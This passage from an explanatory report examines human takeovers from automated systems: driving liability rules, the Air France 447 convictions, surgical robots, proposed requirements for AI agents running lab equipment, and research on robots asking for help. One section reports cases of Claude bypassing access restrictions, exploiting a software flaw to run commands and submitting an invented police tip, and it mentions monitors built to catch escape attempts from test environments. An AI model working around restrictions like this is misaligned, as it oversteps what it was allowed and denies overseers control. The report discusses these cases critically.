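A rule that depends on the exact moment of a handover needs reliable evidence of when it happened. In a British criminal case, the person claiming immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If they argue instead that the car's fallback failed, they only need to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

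The Chinese draft instead puts the burden of proof on a manufacturer or importer that claims a violation had nothing to do with the automated driving. This seems fairer where the company holds the data and understands the software, but traffic violations and criminal charges are handled in different proceedings, so the rules are not direct alternatives.

UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off, how the driver switched it off, and why the car requested a takeover. It also logs minimal risk manoeuvres, detected collisions and any time the car weakened or suppressed the driver's input. Investigators can use these records to tell whether a handover was planned or caused by a failure, and whether the driver switched the system off by pressing the button or turning the wheel.

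The timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second. If events share a timestamp, the record must still show their order, so it may be clear that a request came before a takeover but not exactly how long the driver had. That precision is adequate for a ten-second warning but would be poor for a crash like the Xiaomi SU7's, where about two seconds passed between alert and impact. An error of one second at each end could make that interval seem close to zero or twice as long.

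The Chinese court opinion lets judges order manufacturers and others who hold the records to produce them in full if they are needed to establish the cause of a crash. The UN regulation leaves access to such records to national and regional law.

### The Air France 447 convictions

On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the loss of flight 447. It found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), and fined each company €225,000, the maximum for this offence.

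A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, accepting that they had made mistakes but holding that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. The case depended on whether the pilots' actions, which came between the companies' mistakes and the deaths, broke the causal connection. The appeal court decided that they did not. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

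The court held that earlier action on known risks, including ice in the airspeed probes and inadequate pilot training, could have prevented the accident, Airways reports. Madec said neither company had fully grasped how serious the failure was. On this reasoning, a company can be guilty of a crime if it knows its equipment may suddenly leave pilots with a difficult problem and doesn't prepare them for it, even if the pilots then respond badly.

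The companies knew about the earlier airspeed failures, which supports the case against them. But none of the 13 crews in the BEA's comparison had lost control, which makes it harder to argue that the companies should have expected a crew to do so. The criminal court was answering a different question from the BEA, so its verdict doesn't mean that the pilots flew well, and the BEA's technical findings about their control inputs still stand.

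Both companies had consistently denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. On the day of the judgment, Airbus (2026) said the ruling contradicted the 2023 acquittal, the investigating judges' 2019 dismissal of the case, and the position of the public prosecutors. The prosecutors had asked the first court to drop the charges but later appealed the acquittal. Air France did not react immediately.

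Airbus also announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. The court will decide whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly, without re-examining the facts of the crash. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or send the case back for another trial.

If the conviction stands, it will be a strong counterexample to Elish's argument, because the court placed all the criminal responsibility on the companies. But the conviction took 17 years, and the companies spent most of that time blaming the pilots, who were dead and could not stand trial. No individual executive faced charges, which disappointed some of the Brazilian families.

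### When a surgeon finishes what a robot began

Responsibility is clearest when the surgeon controls the robot throughout. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues argue in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019) that robots like the da Vinci raise no substantial problem of responsibility, because the surgeon makes every decision and can override the robot at any time. They put ROBODOC, which works by itself under supervision, in a different category. Their argument is about ethics, and a court might divide legal liability differently.

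In most legal systems, an injured patient can claim against a surgeon or hospital for careless treatment and against a manufacturer for a defective product. Surgery does not seem to have an equivalent of the British transition period, so these ordinary rules also have to cover handovers. Broadly, the surgeon would be responsible for the plan, the decision to continue and the work done by hand. The manufacturer would be responsible for a defect that stopped the robot or made it cut in the wrong place, and the hospital for poor maintenance or for letting an untrained team use the robot.

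These categories are hard to separate once a robot has stopped halfway. The misplaced knee implant in Singapore looks like a surgeon's error, but the robot may already have partly cut the bone. To divide the blame, a court would need to know the bone's condition when the robot stopped. By the time of the repeat operation, 20 months later, this might have been difficult to establish without images or a detailed log.

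It is also unclear how much responsibility a manufacturer takes on when its employee is in the operating theatre, as with ROBODOC in Singapore. If that employee advised the team to keep trying and the delay harmed the patient, the surgeon would still have made the final decision, but on the company's advice.

Surgeons may be unable to take over from some future robots. Ficuciello and colleagues note that a surgeon can take over from most of today's autonomous systems if something goes wrong. Microsurgery robots, however, could perform tasks at or beyond the limits of human hands. A legal duty to finish such an operation by hand would be meaningless because nobody could fulfil it. The surgeon could still be responsible for starting the operation without another safe way to finish it, and for telling the patient about that risk beforehand.

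## What should be required of AI agents?

An AI agent that controls physical equipment should stop in a state that stays safe without anyone's help. It should call a person early enough for them to work out what is going on, and keep control until they have clearly accepted it. Developers should test this with the people who would get the call, when they do not expect it.

This section concerns agents that plan and carry out physical work with many steps, using robots, vehicles, laboratory equipment or industrial plant. Someone asks for a result, such as a batch of a chemical, and the agent works out the steps and operates the machines. Pilots once learned to do the autopilot's job by hand, but the person asked to take over from an agent may never have been able to do the work. The task may also last all night and follow a plan that nobody has read. One advantage of an agent over an autopilot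 is that it can explain in words what it was doing and answer questions.

### A reaction that stops halfway

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to make a compound overnight. A pump feeds one liquid into another from 1:00 to 2:00. The reaction gives off heat, so a stirrer and a chiller keep the flask at an even 5 °C. After the feed ends, a robot arm has 20 minutes to add a third liquid that stops the reaction, or the product starts to spoil. At 1:40 the arm jams. The agent calls a technician in another building, who has never run this reaction by hand.

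### Would people have the same trouble?

Hardly any of the evidence on takeovers involves AI agents, so applying it to them needs justification. People struggle to take over because they have not been controlling the process, did not expect the request, and may be out of practice. Researchers and accident investigators have found these problems among pilots, drivers and plant operators, whose machines have little in common, so a technician phoned at 1:40 in the morning to take over from an AI agent will probably have them too. But takeover times measured in other settings, such as the 2.7-second average for drivers, don't show how long the technician will need.

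Findings from takeovers that happen within seconds may not apply to tasks that last for hours. Someone with 20 minutes can read a log, look at the flask and phone the chemist, so startle hardly matters. Extra time helps a person who is out of the loop, but it does not give them a skill they never learned. The misplaced knee implant in Singapore also suggests that a takeover can go wrong without any rush.

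A person who takes over a long task also has more to catch up on. The plant operators who came in a quarter to half an hour early already knew their process, but someone taking over from an agent may have to understand nine hours of work on a plan that the agent made that same evening and changed several times. Bainbridge argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. An agent that revised its plan every few seconds would fail this condition, even if its plans were good.

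### Nine requirements

In this table, "strong" means that accidents or experiments with more than one kind of machine support the requirement, and "weak" means that the requirement rests mostly on reasoning. None of the ratings is based on tests of agents like the one in the example.

| Requirement | Support | Test |
|---|---|---|
| State the limits before starting | Moderate | Ask users where the agent might call them, then compare this with where it does |
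| Warn within a measured time budget | Strong, but without figures for agents | Time the people who would get the call, and plan for the slowest |
| Stop in a state that holds without action | Strong | Halt the task at every step and leave it alone |
| Report what was done, what is uncertain and what is urgent | Moderate | Compare people's decisions with and without the report, including when it is wrong |
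| Fail obviously | Strong | Block the agent's route, leave an easy way round, and see whether it stops |
| Obtain explicit acceptance | Moderate | Interrupt a handover and ask everyone who controls what |
| Keep a fallback | Strong | Leave the request unanswered |
| Stay available after the transfer | Weak | Add a second fault once the person has control |
| Test with unpractised people who do not expect the request | Strong | Make an unannounced request after weeks of normal operation |

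#### Before the task starts

The agent could have warned the chemist that the hour of feeding and the 20 minutes after it would be a bad time to lose the robot arm. Drivers responded slightly sooner to requests they could anticipate. In a laboratory, though, the main benefit of a warning is that the chemist might instead start the reaction at nine in the morning, when other people are around.

An agent can only warn of limits it can recognise, though. The Waymo cars that drove into construction zones may not have detected the zones. Written instructions for the technician have a similar weakness. Bainbridge thought it inadequate to expect people to handle unfamiliar events by consulting procedures, because procedures cannot cover every possibility. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

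In the example, the technician has until 2:00 to add the third liquid by hand if the agent stops the feed at 1:40, and until 2:20 if it lets the feed finish. If technicians take 12 minutes on average to answer, reach the bench and do the job, and their times vary in the same proportion as in the earlier driving example, about 9 percent would miss the first deadline and 0.3 percent the second. Letting the feed finish would save some batches, but the technician would arrive at a flask containing 50 percent more of the added liquid. The developer can weigh these risks only after measuring how long technicians really take, including those who sleep through the first call.

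#### Stopping safely

The agent should stop the pump but leave the stirrer and the chiller running, because some of the liquid already in the flask may still be reacting, and its heat could build up without stirring and cooling. A surgical team likewise leaves in place a robot arm that is holding back bleeding. As long as the stirrer and the chiller keep working, only the batch is at risk while the technician crosses the site.

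The technician also needs to see how much of its capacity the equipment is using to hold that state. A chiller working at 95 percent keeps the flask at the same temperature as one working at 40 percent, but it has almost no capacity left. The autopilot on China Airlines 006 similarly kept the wings nearly level until it reached its limit.

#### Explaining the problem

Bainbridge lists four things a computer can advise on, taken from work by Thompson in 1981: the underlying causes of a problem, the relative importance of its parts, the actions available, and how to carry them out. A useful first message to the technician would be short: the arm has jammed, the feed is off, and the flask is stable at 5 °C. To save the batch, somebody has to add the third liquid by 2:00. If nobody does, the product will spoil but the flask will stay safe. The agent does not know whether the arm spilled anything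 when it jammed.

The last two points matter as much as the deadline. A technician who thinks the flask is about to overheat may run, skip the gloves and pour too fast. In the drone experiment, giving people a reason generally helped them, but some chose badly because the message did not highlight the available solutions.

In *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's essay that applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, Friedrichsen points out that these systems often present their errors with too much confidence, which makes the errors harder to spot. The technician therefore needs some way to check the agent's account, however fluent it is, and an ordinary thermometer in the flask would be enough. Bainbridge mentions a similar suggestion from the 1970s that plants should wire the displays of their most important readings directly to the instruments and use computer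 displays only for detail.

#### Stopping at a restriction

A capable agent that meets an obstacle might not ask a person to take over, because it can often find a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its AI model, Claude, did this on real websites. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. In other cases it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that this was a police department's online tip form and that the tip was invented.

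Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. But the agents that worked around a restriction could have stopped when they reached it and asked a person. Rijo reports that most of the cases came to light only later, in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026, and that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs affected. The cases show that agents sometimes work around restrictions instead of asking, but not how often. They also took place on computers, so they are indirect evidence about robots.

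Unlike in a silent failure, the machine handled the problem here, but by a method nobody had approved. Similarly, a laboratory agent whose arm jammed might use a second arm to reach past a safety guard and tip the bottle into the flask. That might work nine times out of ten, and the sleeping technician would not notice. For an agent, failing obviously therefore has to include respecting restrictions. If it cannot finish the task within them, it should stop and report that.

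#### Passing control and staying available

A technician who replies "OK" from bed has read the message but has not taken over. The agent should keep the flask stable until the technician is at the bench and confirms which equipment they are taking over. They might take the arm and the pump and leave the chiller to the agent, which is fine if the display shows the same division that the technician confirmed. The agent should then lock itself out of the arm's controls, so that the arm does not start moving when somebody frees it. Accidents with aircraft and cars are good evidence of what happens when nobody is sure who has control. There is less evidence on which way of accepting control works best.

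After the transfer, the agent can keep watching the temperature, answer questions and recall where it put things. This seems useful to somebody who has just taken over, but help can also get in the way. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. An agent that has handed over control should probably answer when asked, warn of danger and otherwise keep quiet.

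#### If nobody comes

At 1:58 a.m. the technician still has not accepted control. A reservoir above the flask, with a valve on a timer, could release the third liquid without the arm, the agent or a person. This is a serious objection to calling anyone, because a cheap valve would be more reliable than an unpractised person at two in the morning.

The objection is right for faults that the designers have foreseen. The earlier decision rule leads to the same conclusion, because a person who has never done the job has a high chance of failing even when they arrive in time. Even with the valve, somebody still has to find out why the arm jammed and whether the batch is usable, but that work can wait until morning.

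The valve is a good fallback because it shares almost nothing with the system that failed. A second AI agent watching the first would be more flexible, but it might share the first one's model or temperature sensor. A person is most useful when nobody foresaw the fault and the process can wait.

#### Testing the people

People respond better to emergencies they expect, so a demonstration in which a developer's own engineer stands by for a planned fault shows only the best case. For a more realistic test, a laboratory could run the system normally for several weeks and then stage the arm failure with water in the flask, without telling the technicians which night it would happen.

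This matters more as agents get better. Bainbridge wrote that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Friedrichsen adds that the loss of skill was not yet visible with AI agents, because most people had been using them for only a few months and still did much of the work themselves. One solution Friedrichsen considers is a new job, "AI fixer", for people who keep their skills by doing the work by hand and step in when an agent fails. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but the job would suit a laboratory, where one chemist on each shift could regularly run reactions manually.

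### How a robot decides to ask for help

All of this depends on the agent recognising that it needs help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots whose next steps come from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such models can be confident and wrong, so a robot cannot rely on the model's confidence alone.

KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The method works like this:

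1. The language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses a letter, and the software records the probability it assigned to each one.
3. The software discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks a person to choose.

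With made-up numbers, the model might give the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.30. If the threshold is 0.20, both are above it, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. At 0.40, only the plastic bowl is, so the robot would put it in the microwave without asking.

#### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. The researchers collect N example situations and label the correct step in each. They give each example the score

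s = 1 − p(correct option)

where p is the probability that the model assigned. A high score means the model thought the right answer unlikely. If the acceptable failure rate is ε, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Calling that score q, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. For a target of 85 percent, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st score is 0.80, the threshold is 0.20.

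This works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. In 341 of the 401 possible positions, the new score is no higher than q, so the correct option is kept at least 341/401 of the time, or just over 85 percent. The model's probabilities do not have to be accurate for this to hold. In one comparison, the robot reached the right plan as often with GPT-3.5, an older model, as with the researchers' main model, but it had to ask in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

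The 85 percent is an average over many possible sets of examples, and any one set might be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues therefore made the threshold slightly stricter, so that they could be 99 percent sure of reaching the target with the set they had. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by its worst step, the one where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability. A longer task has more chances to include a bad step, which tends to lower the threshold and produce more questions, a drawback for an agent that works all night while the people who could answer may be asleep.

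#### How often it asks

In a test, a real robot arm had to sort three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were available to it. The target was 75 percent.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Adding up the model's probabilities without calibration | 72% | 72% | 100% |
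| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking a person for help nearly doubled the robot's success rate, but the robot needed help in almost every task, even though each task had only three items. Someone who has to answer questions at more than half the steps might as well stay beside the robot, where they would at least be in the loop, unlike the technician.

The method also does not cover the kind of failure in the laboratory example. In the kitchen test, the robot had the right plan 87 percent of the time but completed the task only 76 percent, so some failures happened while it was carrying out a correct plan. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the robot can execute what it chooses and the person answers correctly. Choosing between two bowls is easy, but a tired technician choosing between two ways to stop a reaction might get it wrong, and the guarantee would no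 longer hold.

### Later methods

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements rather than choosing from a short list of steps. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) explain in *INSIGHT* that KnowNo does not carry over directly to these models, because a movement can go wrong gradually, as when a gripper drifts off target, without any single bad choice. They trained a small program to track how the model's uncertainty changes during each movement and to call for help when the pattern suggests a problem.

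Karli and colleagues had an expert label each step in past runs as needing help or not. A program trained on these labels called for help at 47 percent of the steps in runs that failed and 5 percent in runs that succeeded. With a conformal threshold on one measure of uncertainty, the rates were 12 and 3 percent. When the program was trained only on whether each run had succeeded, it raised few false alarms but called for help at just 11 percent of the steps in failed runs. Good detection therefore took a lot of expert labelling, which is partly subjective.

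#### Asking a question or asking for hands

A robot may need help because the instruction is unclear or because it cannot do the job. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a system that tells these two cases apart. It generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, describes the results in words and compares them with the instruction. It then adds a "none of the above" option and uses a conformal threshold to discard options. If one result remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to steer the arm.

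Yuan and colleagues tested a robot that had to put a cup in one of two bins. People intervened in 6 percent of the steps when the robot could ask them questions, 10 percent when a person watched throughout and stepped in at will, and 16 percent when the robot called for help whenever several versions of its control program disagreed. The differences were less consistent when the robot had to fit a peg into a hole, where the figures were 5, 6 and 26 percent. The researchers counted each question as a single step because answering is easier than steering, which favours the system that asks questions.

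The distinction would be valuable in a laboratory because a chemist can answer a question about which bottle to use by text message, while a jammed arm needs somebody at the bench. But the system has to predict correctly what its movements will do, and a new kind of fault, such as a worn joint, could make those predictions wrong without making them uncertain.

#### Asking only when help would help

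*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also takes the person's likely contribution into account. It learned from 134 simulated missions to estimate how well a robot would do alone and how much an intervention would achieve. Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. They could not watch it all the time because they also had to check objects it had detected.

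| Average per ten-minute session | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 596 m² | 678 m² |

The fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds. People also reported a lower workload with the learned requests than with the fixed rules, though they did not trust the robot significantly more. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a real takeover, because people had to notice the alert while busy, work out what was wrong and give the robot a new route. But they had just been trained and knew that alerts might come. Jiang and colleagues also note that their simulated users responded at once, whereas real people may delay or ignore an alert.

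Before a policy like this controls anything dangerous, it should be changed to trigger the fallback when a person is unlikely to help. At present it tends not to ask in that situation, which makes sense for a robot stuck in a bush, because the robot can keep trying. But if the robot is handling a flask of reacting chemicals, it should use the fallback, because neither the robot nor the person can be expected to fix the problem.

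### What existing rules and products cover

Cars approved under UN Regulation 157 already meet several of the nine requirements, including a minimum warning time and a fallback. The methods used in research robots mostly address the narrower problem of deciding when to ask a person. A robot using any of these methods could still drop what it was holding while it waited for an answer.

AI developers and robot operators have adopted some of the other parts. Waymo's remote assistants can respond to a car's request for information without taking over the driving, which avoids a handover. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that detects a model trying to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Rijo, after the October cases the company also switched off live internet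 access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Blocking an action and ending the task is a good response on a computer, where stopping usually does little harm. In the laboratory, it could stop the stirrer and the chiller as well as the pump. A monitor for physical work would have to track which equipment must keep running, and this changes from step to step.

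The time people need to take over changes from one task to the next, which makes AI agents harder to regulate than cars. The UN could settle on ten seconds of warning because every car under that rule does the same job on similar roads. An agent might run a heated reaction on Monday and sort frozen samples on Tuesday, so no single warning time would suit it. A regulator could instead require the developer to measure how long people take to respond in each kind of task, and to show that the equipment stays safe for longer than the slowest person needs.
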